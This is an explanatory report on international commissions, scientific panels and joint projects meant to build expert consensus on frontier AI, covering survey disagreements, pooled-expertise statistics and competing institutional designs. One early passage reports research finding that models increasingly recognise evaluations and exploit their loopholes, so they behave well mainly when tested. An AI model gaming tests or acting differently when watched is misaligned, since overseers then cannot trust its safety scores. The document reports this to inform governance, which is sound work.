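# Commissions, Panels and Joint Projects for Agreement on Frontier AI

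## What these bodies are and what they are for

Governments, universities and companies have set up or proposed bodies to work out a shared view of the most capable AI systems. Some are panels of scientists who review published research. Others are national commissions, government laboratories that test AI models, or research projects that several organisations run together. Their members know different things about the technology and often disagree about how dangerous it is and how fast it is advancing.

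Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the term refers to different models each year. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, where older AI programs usually did one. Only a handful of companies build frontier systems, and most of the computing power is in two countries. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 scientists wrote under a mandate from the General Assembly, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

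A scientific assessment is a structured review in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, for use by policymakers. The usual model is the IPCC, the climate panel. Assessors don't run experiments. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assessed the risks of frontier AI with guidance from more than 100 experts and made no policy recommendations. Similarly, the findings of the UN's AI panel should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so they should answer questions that governments face without telling them what to do. An assessment might estimate how often a safeguard fails under attack and leave governments to decide whether to require that safeguard by law.

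Consensus here has a weaker meaning than in everyday use. It is a statement that the members of a body broadly accept, and it may include an agreed account of where they disagree. Members of the UN panel, for example, did not have to endorse every point in its report. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay from late 2024 on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), suggests that consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody yet knows. Even that modest agreement would probably be useful, because a government that cannot tell a gap in knowledge from a dispute will have trouble responding to either.

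### The questions in dispute

One question is whether present safeguards are adequate. These include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. Developers test them before release, but Bengio and colleagues found that such tests have become harder to trust because models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

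A second dispute concerns how soon AI might automate AI research, and what would follow. If AI systems could do the work of the people who build them, progress might accelerate sharply. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting events. It asked them what they would expect to happen to the pace of progress and to society under several hypothetical conditions. METR chose this design because people can accept the same measurement of a model's research skill and still draw very different conclusions from it, so more measurement alone will not end that kind of disagreement.

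People also disagree about which capabilities should trigger restrictions. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if risks outpace human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). The Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat too, because it believes China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Experts can resolve the factual part of this dispute, such as whether a given model helps an amateur attack a power grid. But how much risk to accept to keep up with a rival is a political choice, and no panel of scientists has special authority over it.

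### Who knows what

AI companies can inspect their models' internal parameters, test versions that the public never sees and study records of how people use the released ones. Outsiders depend on model access, which is permission to test or inspect a company's system. This access ranges from ordinary use to inspection of the parameters themselves. The OECD essay describes the imbalance as it stood a few years ago. Industry produced 51 of the most notable models of 2023, while academia produced 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022, when over 70% went to industry. The large developers published almost nothing about their products' effects on society.

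Universities have research methods and more freedom to publish results that a company would find awkward. They also have specialists of whom AI companies employ few or none, such as epidemiologists and historians of arms control. They mostly lack the computing power to build a frontier model, and unless a company gives them access, they can study only what has been publicly released.

Governments have classified information about who might misuse AI, and they have legal powers. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). A university could not have done that, nor could a rival company. Governments can also bring experts together. The *International AI Safety Report* exists because the states at the 2023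 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it. But the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Several have responded by founding an AI institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI.

Different groups hold different information about whether a new model makes a biological attack more likely. The company can run the model without its safeguards. Academic biologists know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and so what a meaningful test would look like. An intelligence service may know whether any group is trying to carry out such an attack. Any of them could give a confident but wrong answer if it relied only on its own information.

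The climate panel relies mostly on public and academic research, which protects its independence, meaning its experts' freedom from direction by governments, companies or funders. An AI body that did the same would miss much of the evidence. But if it relies on companies for that evidence, it risks its legitimacy, meaning that governments and the public may not accept that it is entitled to speak on the question at all.

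### Four jobs

The phrase "an international body for AI" covers at least four different jobs, though people often use it as if there were only one. A 2023 map of institutional functions divides these jobs more finely. The biological example helps to distinguish them.

*Assessing evidence* means reading the existing studies on whether AI helps novices make weapons and judging how strong those studies are. *Setting standards* means deciding which test a developer should run before release and which precaution should follow from each result. *Checking compliance* means finding out whether a particular company ran the test and took the precaution. *Doing new research* means inventing a better test or a safeguard that withstands a determined attacker.

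The jobs need different people and powers. An assessment panel needs breadth and a reputation for fairness, and it can work largely from published papers. Inspectors need access to the model and some legal authority, or a company can refuse them. Researchers need computing power and time, and they will want freedom to pursue ideas that may fail. Combining the jobs can do harm, because a company may talk openly to scientists who are writing a review but say much less once the same people can penalise it.

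Progress on one job, such as setting standards, is easy to mistake for progress on another, such as oversight. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer sets out how it will manage risks as its models improve. The frameworks are standards of a sort, but the companies wrote them for themselves, and most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. Publishing a framework does not mean that anyone outside the company checks it.

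### How far the experts disagree

Surveys are the best available measure of the disagreement, but they need careful reading. The largest recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The 277 experts who answered the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so "expert" includes many people who have never built an AI system.

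In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. Some individual estimates are much higher, such as that of the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

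*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming numbers from a different method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For 18 of these, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no further measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The study set a lower bar for catastrophe than LEAP did, counting a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

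The lower bar does not explain the whole gap. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%. That is less than the Delphi panel's figure for a single risk, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians, and because only the Delphi panel counted intangible harm. Still, two groups of a few hundred well-informed people gave fairly different answers to similar questions less than a year apart.

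The Delphi experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. Each could name three top concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the experts had picked at random.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, from a LEAP round in April and May 2026. The round defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That 26-year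 range reflects the median expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts.

Other groups expect it much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where nearly 2,000 forecasts in February 2026 averaged a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, under yet another definition. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey whose respondents gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. That test requires at least as much ability as LEAP's, so the twenty-year difference must come largely from who answered.

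Answers to a question in LEAP's 2025 round show more clearly how far individual experts disagree. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

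Older surveys are now useful mainly as lessons in method. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, among the 1,321 who got that version of the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Wording affected the answers, since the same researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. When a team at University College London simply asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, existential threat did not dominate the answers, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are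 AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Results also depend on who responds. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on much the same question that had produced 16.2%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection.

Agreement on action may be easier to find than agreement on probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Even someone who sees only a 5% chance of disaster may well want to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, found something similar among 350 foreign policy experts. They disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035,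 but only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with it.

### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for clear evidence of a risk, and for experts to agree about it, may leave too little time to act. This problem is called the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting early also has a drawback, because governments can entrench measures that turn out not to work.

They also give the example of several companies that tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. But the tests also didn't show that the models would give such help. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, rather than withholding them, perhaps unnecessarily, or releasing them unchanged despite the possible danger. In principle, researchers could have obtained firmer evidence by giving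 a large group of novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the results. But such a trial takes months, and by the time it finished, the developers would probably have moved on to a more capable model, on which the results would have little bearing.

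## Why pool expertise, and why one institution is not enough

If every group holds only part of the evidence, it makes sense to ask several groups and combine their answers. How much this helps depends less on how many people a body consults than on whether those people tend to make the same mistakes.

### What another expert adds

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information a group of experts provides when their errors are correlated. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the share of attacks that will get past a model's safeguards. All are equally accurate, so their errors have the same variance, s². The correlation between any two experts' errors is r. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

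Averaging n independent estimates cuts the error variance to s²/n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because part of each expert's error recurs in the other n − 1 estimates. A group of m independent experts, whose average has a variance of s²/m, does equally well when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

By this formula, 100 experts with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 100/50.5, or about 2, independent experts. Ten experts with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5. Adding people to the group of 100 would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. These correlations are illustrative, not measurements of AI experts. But the general result holds widely, and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, note that an extra correlated expert usually adds surprisingly little.

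Experts make correlated errors because they read the same papers, learned the same methods and hear one another's arguments. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled several such causes and found that a central one was how strongly the pieces of evidence correlate with one another. They also collected measurements from other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Studies of doctors found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models 0.82 to 0.96. These are correlations between opinions, but the formula requires correlations between errors. The two can differ, since two perfect forecasters would agree completely and make no errors.

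A body on frontier AI can gain more by adding people from other sectors than by adding more from the same one. Suppose that errors correlate at 0.5 between people in the same sector and at 0.1 between people in different sectors. Thirty company researchers would then be worth about 1.9 independent experts. Ten people each from companies, universities and governments would be worth 4, because each person's errors would correlate strongly with those of only nine others and weakly with those of the remaining twenty. These numbers are again invented, but the mixed group does better whenever errors correlate more within sectors than between them. An earlier analysis by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu summarise, showed that a newcomer who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than the most accurate candidate still available. Asking several AI models would not solve the problem,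 because their errors correlate too, and more strongly among the more capable ones, according to research reviewed in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

The formula ignores biases that everyone shares, which averaging cannot remove, and it assumes that panel members only average their estimates, when real panels also argue about them. But for frontier AI, its most serious omission is unequal access to information. Suppose nine outside academics and one company researcher estimate how often a safeguard fails. The researcher has seen the test logs and is typically off by 1 percentage point. The academics are typically off by 4, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The plain average of all ten estimates is typically off by about 2.7 points, much worse than the researcher's estimate alone. It would be better for the researcher to show the others the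 logs, but the researcher's employer may not allow it and has an interest in what the panel concludes.

So the statistics are a reason to prefer a body that draws on several sectors and lets its members see one another's evidence, but they don't show whether one body can do this for the whole world.

### Four tensions

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a single process could hardly meet every goal of an ideal assessment. Such an assessment would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data and win the acceptance of governments everywhere. They think each goal is hard to meet on its own, and that steps towards one tend to undermine another. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, held with the University of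 Oxford's AI governance initiative.

Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to produce, but each additional government needs time to read, comment and object. In the climate panel, 195 governments must approve summaries line by line, and an assessment typically takes five to seven years. The UK government organised the first *International AI Safety Report*, and an interim version came out within about six months of the Bletchley summit. But that report involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and followed procedures that the UK had set by itself.

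A broader report is also harder to keep coherent. It gives its members more to disagree about, and countries that care most about the dangers of frontier AI may feel that their subject has been lost. But a narrow report on those dangers may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, among which Pouget and colleagues place China and France as well as poorer states. The Irish representative dissented on the UK-led report because its tone seemed too negative. The same division has since appeared in the more than 1,500 written submissions received before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group that put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

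Scientific assessments traditionally rely on peer-reviewed papers, but much of the important research on frontier AI appears outside journals because its authors want it to have an effect quickly. Companies also hold much of the newest evidence and can choose what to release. The UK-led report accepted some work without peer review but had no way to take in confidential data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the AI institutes, collect company data, then filter, combine and anonymise it. This would help, but readers who doubted a finding still couldn't check the data behind it as they could with a published paper.

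Scientific independence and government buy-in are hard to combine. Critics have accused the climate panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, and the temptation is probably greatest where the science is least certain, as with the likelihood of future AI disasters. Leaving governments out also has drawbacks. The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which scientists largely run, has produced solid findings on climate change in Antarctica, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. The UN's committee on atomic radiation takes a middle course, in which governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee has only 31 member countries and avoids questions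 of economic benefit.

### Two reports and a choice of host

Their remedy is two reports. The United Nations would run a slow, broad process in which governments and scientists write together, over a cycle of several years, about both the benefits and the risks of AI. A different organisation would publish a report at least once a year on only the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it should cover.

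The two would have formal links. The UN might request the annual report as an input to its own work, and each body could observe the other's meetings or share some of its experts. But neither should have to wait for the other, because a diplomatic quarrel at the UN could then hold up the annual report. An outside report can also have influence without a formal link. The UN's work drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned, because people thought the review was good.

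Pouget and colleagues set four criteria for the annual report's host:

- *Competence*: it has the money, connections, expertise and experience.
- *Independence*: it can draw on governments and companies without any of them capturing it.
- *Robustness*: political or commercial disputes among its members and funders do not distort its work.
- *Global inclusiveness*: it attracts a wide range of countries, including at the very least those that do most to develop advanced AI.

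They then rated the network of AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

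The institutes had technical staff and close contact with companies, but they were new and belonged to a small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had long experience producing yearly expert reports. However, it acts by consensus among 38 governments, and China is not a member. The International Science Council had broad membership and no government in charge, but its funding tends to come project by project, and companies might take it less seriously than they would a government body.

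These ratings were first impressions, relative to one another, and are now more than two years old. The reasons behind them still matter more than the grades. The network rated "strong" for robustness largely because it had few members, which is also why it rated "weak" for inclusiveness. A host that admitted China would probably have to give up some of that robustness. The scheme therefore leaves these tensions unresolved, and they have to be weighed when choosing a host.

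Pouget and colleagues concede that if the world could manage only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would be the most viable. The UN has since gone some way in that direction, with a scientific panel that reports every year.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

The case for a separate annual report depends heavily on the pace of AI progress. A convenient measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of expert work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

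METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UN panel's July report gave a range of four to seven months. METR published the latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This news report relies on The Information's account of the update.

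If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. The table shows this growth for an annual report and for the climate panel's five-to-seven-year cycle.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 104,000 times | 10.6 million times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times | 2.1 million times |
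| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | 4,100 times |

The table shows that a report on a climate-style schedule would describe systems no longer in use. The table's larger figures are not forecasts, because five years of doubling every 3.6 months would turn a 40-hour task into one of about 2,000 working years, and the measure would lose its meaning long before that.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the measure, but not all of them count against this conclusion. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons became less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,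 so equal multiples do not represent equal progress. Models also do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A more damaging objection is that progress in real workplaces may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown far more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. Even if the horizon for real work doubled only every two years, which would be very slow by any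 of these measures, it would still grow almost sixfold over a five-year cycle, compared with about 1.4 times in a year.

An annual report also becomes outdated at the faster rates. If it closes to new evidence two months before publication, a reader just before the next edition is relying on evidence at least 14 months old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown about fifteenfold since then. The annual report would need shorter updates between editions, at least for its chapter on capabilities. The slow report could stick to subjects that change more slowly, such as how labour markets adjust or which harms governments consider intolerable.

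### The case for one central body

Dividing the work has drawbacks, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp described many of them in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), before most of today's AI bodies existed. Maas also co-wrote the two-report proposal. The paper covers governance in general, including rules and oversight, and defines centralisation as the extent to which a single global institution handles a set of AI issues. Its evidence comes from the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements.

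The most obvious drawback of having separate bodies is duplication. Each needs its own secretariat and has to compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts. Participants must spread their money and staff across all of them, which is hardest for poor countries and campaign groups. Separate bodies can also undermine each other's goals. For years, the international agreement that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and no environmental body had the authority over the separate treaties to resolve the conflict.

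Division also allows forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. Wealthy countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to handle it at the UN's trade and development conference and moved it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. A strong central body makes this harder. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

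The summer of 2026 could serve as an example. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 met in France from 15 to 17 June, with AI executives joining the leaders for a working lunch. Eight days later, the United States opened a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Three UN events overlapped in Geneva between 6 and 10 July. One was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and another included the first meeting of a new commission of about 44 heads of state, company executives and UN officials. China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai a week later, followed by meetings of Asia-Pacific governments.

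Some of these ventures have little money or time. The Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, and the UN scientific panel's lasts three years. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought Pax Silica's funding was small for its ambitions. Its first call for proposals listed three expected awards of between $1 million and $50 million.

Rival blocs are a more serious worry than overfull schedules. On 16 July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World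 AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Several experts at the discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together split AI governance into a Chinese and an American camp. They also described WAICO as mostly for show, with few African members. That doesn't quite match the list of founders, which includes 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The camps are also not completely separate, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. This might reflect a healthy refusal to take sides, or simply forum shopping.

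### Replies, and what design can change

Cihon and colleagues do not conclude that the world should centralise. Large institutions take a long time to build, especially when they have many members. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% tariff cut in 8 months. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. A central body is also a single target for lobbyists, and if it fails, it may discredit later attempts. It will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, imposed few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

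Forum shopping sometimes does good, too. When talks on landmines stalled in the established arms forum, campaigners and willing governments took the issue elsewhere and produced the treaty that bans them. Separate bodies can also learn to work together without anyone in charge. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN's most plausible role was like an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions without adding new ones. But bringing separate arrangements together can be slow, and trade agreements took decades to merge into the WTO.

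Most of these arguments concern rules, and some of them weaken when the job is to assess evidence. A company cannot obey two contradictory laws, but two reports that disagree may alert readers to a real uncertainty. By the correlated-judges formula, adding a second report with its own authors and evidence can also help more than doubling the first report's staff. The gain depends on how separate the two reports are. Participants in the same discussion saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of the UN panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report*. But Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and they draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Governments may also forum-shop for evidence by citing whichever report suits them.

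Politically divided countries can use the same assessment even when they do not share institutions. Participants noted that the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They also thought that the United States and China might split over technical standards for AI agents. Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether separate bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. Under that proposal, the shared categories would count as cooperation and a split over standards would count as a conflict.

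The tension between breadth and coherence looks the easiest to manage through the way a body is organized. The body can divide its work among separate groups or publish short reports on single subjects, as the UN panel plans to do on child safety and the environment. This costs money, and it will not make governments agree on which subject matters most.

Including many countries slows a report down mainly when their governments must approve the text. Choosing scientists from many countries is much quicker. The UN panel has members from all five UN regions and still intends to report annually. Negotiating wording among nearly 200 governments will probably always be slow, although a body can limit the negotiation to a short summary.

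Better access rules and trusted intermediaries could bring company data into an assessment sooner. Some of the conflict with peer review would remain, because outsiders cannot fully check evidence they are not allowed to see.

The conflict between independence and government buy-in seems unavoidable. Governments may weaken a report's findings if they can change them, and may ignore the report if they can't. The best argument for having two reports, one that governments can change and one that they can't, is that each runs a different risk. Someone still has to persuade governments to act on the independent report.

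No arrangement of institutions can make the United States and China consent. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, and the panel's sponsors took the negotiations to the OECD, of which China is not a member.

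## Proposals for a commission on frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to work out which jobs belong together if several bodies are to share the work. It appeared in July, a few months before the Bletchley summit. Its eleven authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might need to perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, developing frontier systems, and widening access to them. The other four concern rulemaking: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. By 2023, the OECD and the G7 had begun building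 consensus, and technical bodies had begun setting standards, but hardly anyone was helping countries apply standards or checking whether developers followed them.

Ho and colleagues then grouped the functions into four model institutions. They put functions together if one would help with another and if existing organisations offered a precedent.

| Model institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties |
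|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus | Climate, biodiversity and ozone panels | Little existing research; politicisation |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, support their use, monitor compliance, control inputs | Civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Persuading states to join; keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI and widen access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology; access alone may not help poor countries |
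| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Model access; drawing researchers away from companies |

They do not claim this grouping is the best, and existing organisations could take on some of the roles. They call the Commission and the AI Safety Project an obvious pairing, because a body that reviews research could later do some of its own.

They also matched the functions to four goals. They judged that building consensus would help spread beneficial technology and make AI development safer, but would not harmonise regulation or reduce geopolitical risks. So even if the Commission convinced every government that a danger was real, each might still fear that a rival would ignore it.

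### What the commission would do

Governments would set up the Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to assess what research shows. Its subjects would be broader than its name suggests, and Ho and colleagues mention AI's potential for sustainable development, the distribution of its benefits and the effect of regulation on innovation. They also mention dual-use capabilities, which people can use for good or harm.

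One reason to start a commission early was that experts already disagreed, and Ho and colleagues thought the disagreement might grow as AI's effects multiplied. Another was that countries might have to act together on some dangers before any harm occurred, which is hard without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. Experts still disagree widely, though participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw views on risk converging.

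Ideally, countries from all over the world would be represented in the main decision-making bodies, while scientists would make up most of the working groups. Ho and colleagues wanted highly competent experts from the forefront of AI development who could keep reinterpreting the field as it changed. Many such experts work for AI companies, so they would have a conflict of interest.

Ho and colleagues also thought that the Commission would benefit from, and might require, a clear buffer between the experts and the officials who act on their countries' interests. Climate science provides much of this buffer, because a government that presses for a doubtful sentence faces decades of published work and a large community of scientists who know it well. AI has no equally robust discipline, so political interests would meet less resistance if member states nominated the experts, as they do for the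 climate panel.

One of their suggestions would weaken the buffer further. They write that if legitimacy is the main concern, the Commission could adopt line-by-line approval, provided every change is consistent with the underlying scientific report. That condition offers less protection when the science is uncertain, because many different wordings would be consistent with it.

### Thin science and a shared vocabulary

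The climate assessment that Ho and colleagues used for comparison had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse. They suggested that the Commission could attract more research by holding conferences and workshops and publishing research agendas.

A commission could also start by writing a conceptual framework, a common set of terms and ideas that lets researchers combine separate strands of work, as the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity did. This might help with surveys of AI experts, which define catastrophe and AGI differently. A framework would make it easier to tell how much of the gap between two surveys comes from wording, though it would not make the respondents agree.

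Research on AI is less scarce than it was in 2023. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that there is still very little evidence on something as basic as what people use the models for. A commission founded today would have plenty of research to draw on, but companies would still hold much of the evidence it most needed.

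Ho and colleagues considered the objective of their proposed commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that a commission could build consensus effectively, especially if it aimed at broad political representation. The pace of AI might call for advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority.

### Who convenes, and who chooses the experts

Later designs differ most in how they divide control between scientists, governments and companies. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety in the *Financial Times* article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the panel's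 design principles. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

In April 2025, while UN members were negotiating the mandate of a scientific panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested detailed rules for the panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. All three worked at Oxford, and Trager had co-written the 2023 paper with Ho. Later in 2025, Bommasani proposed that a scientific conference take the lead. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has little in common with the others beyond its subject.

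| Design | Convener | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Governments | Open; perhaps member states | Open; perhaps governments, line by line | Open |
| International Panel on AI Safety | Open | Open, but scientists would lead | Open | "Regularly" |
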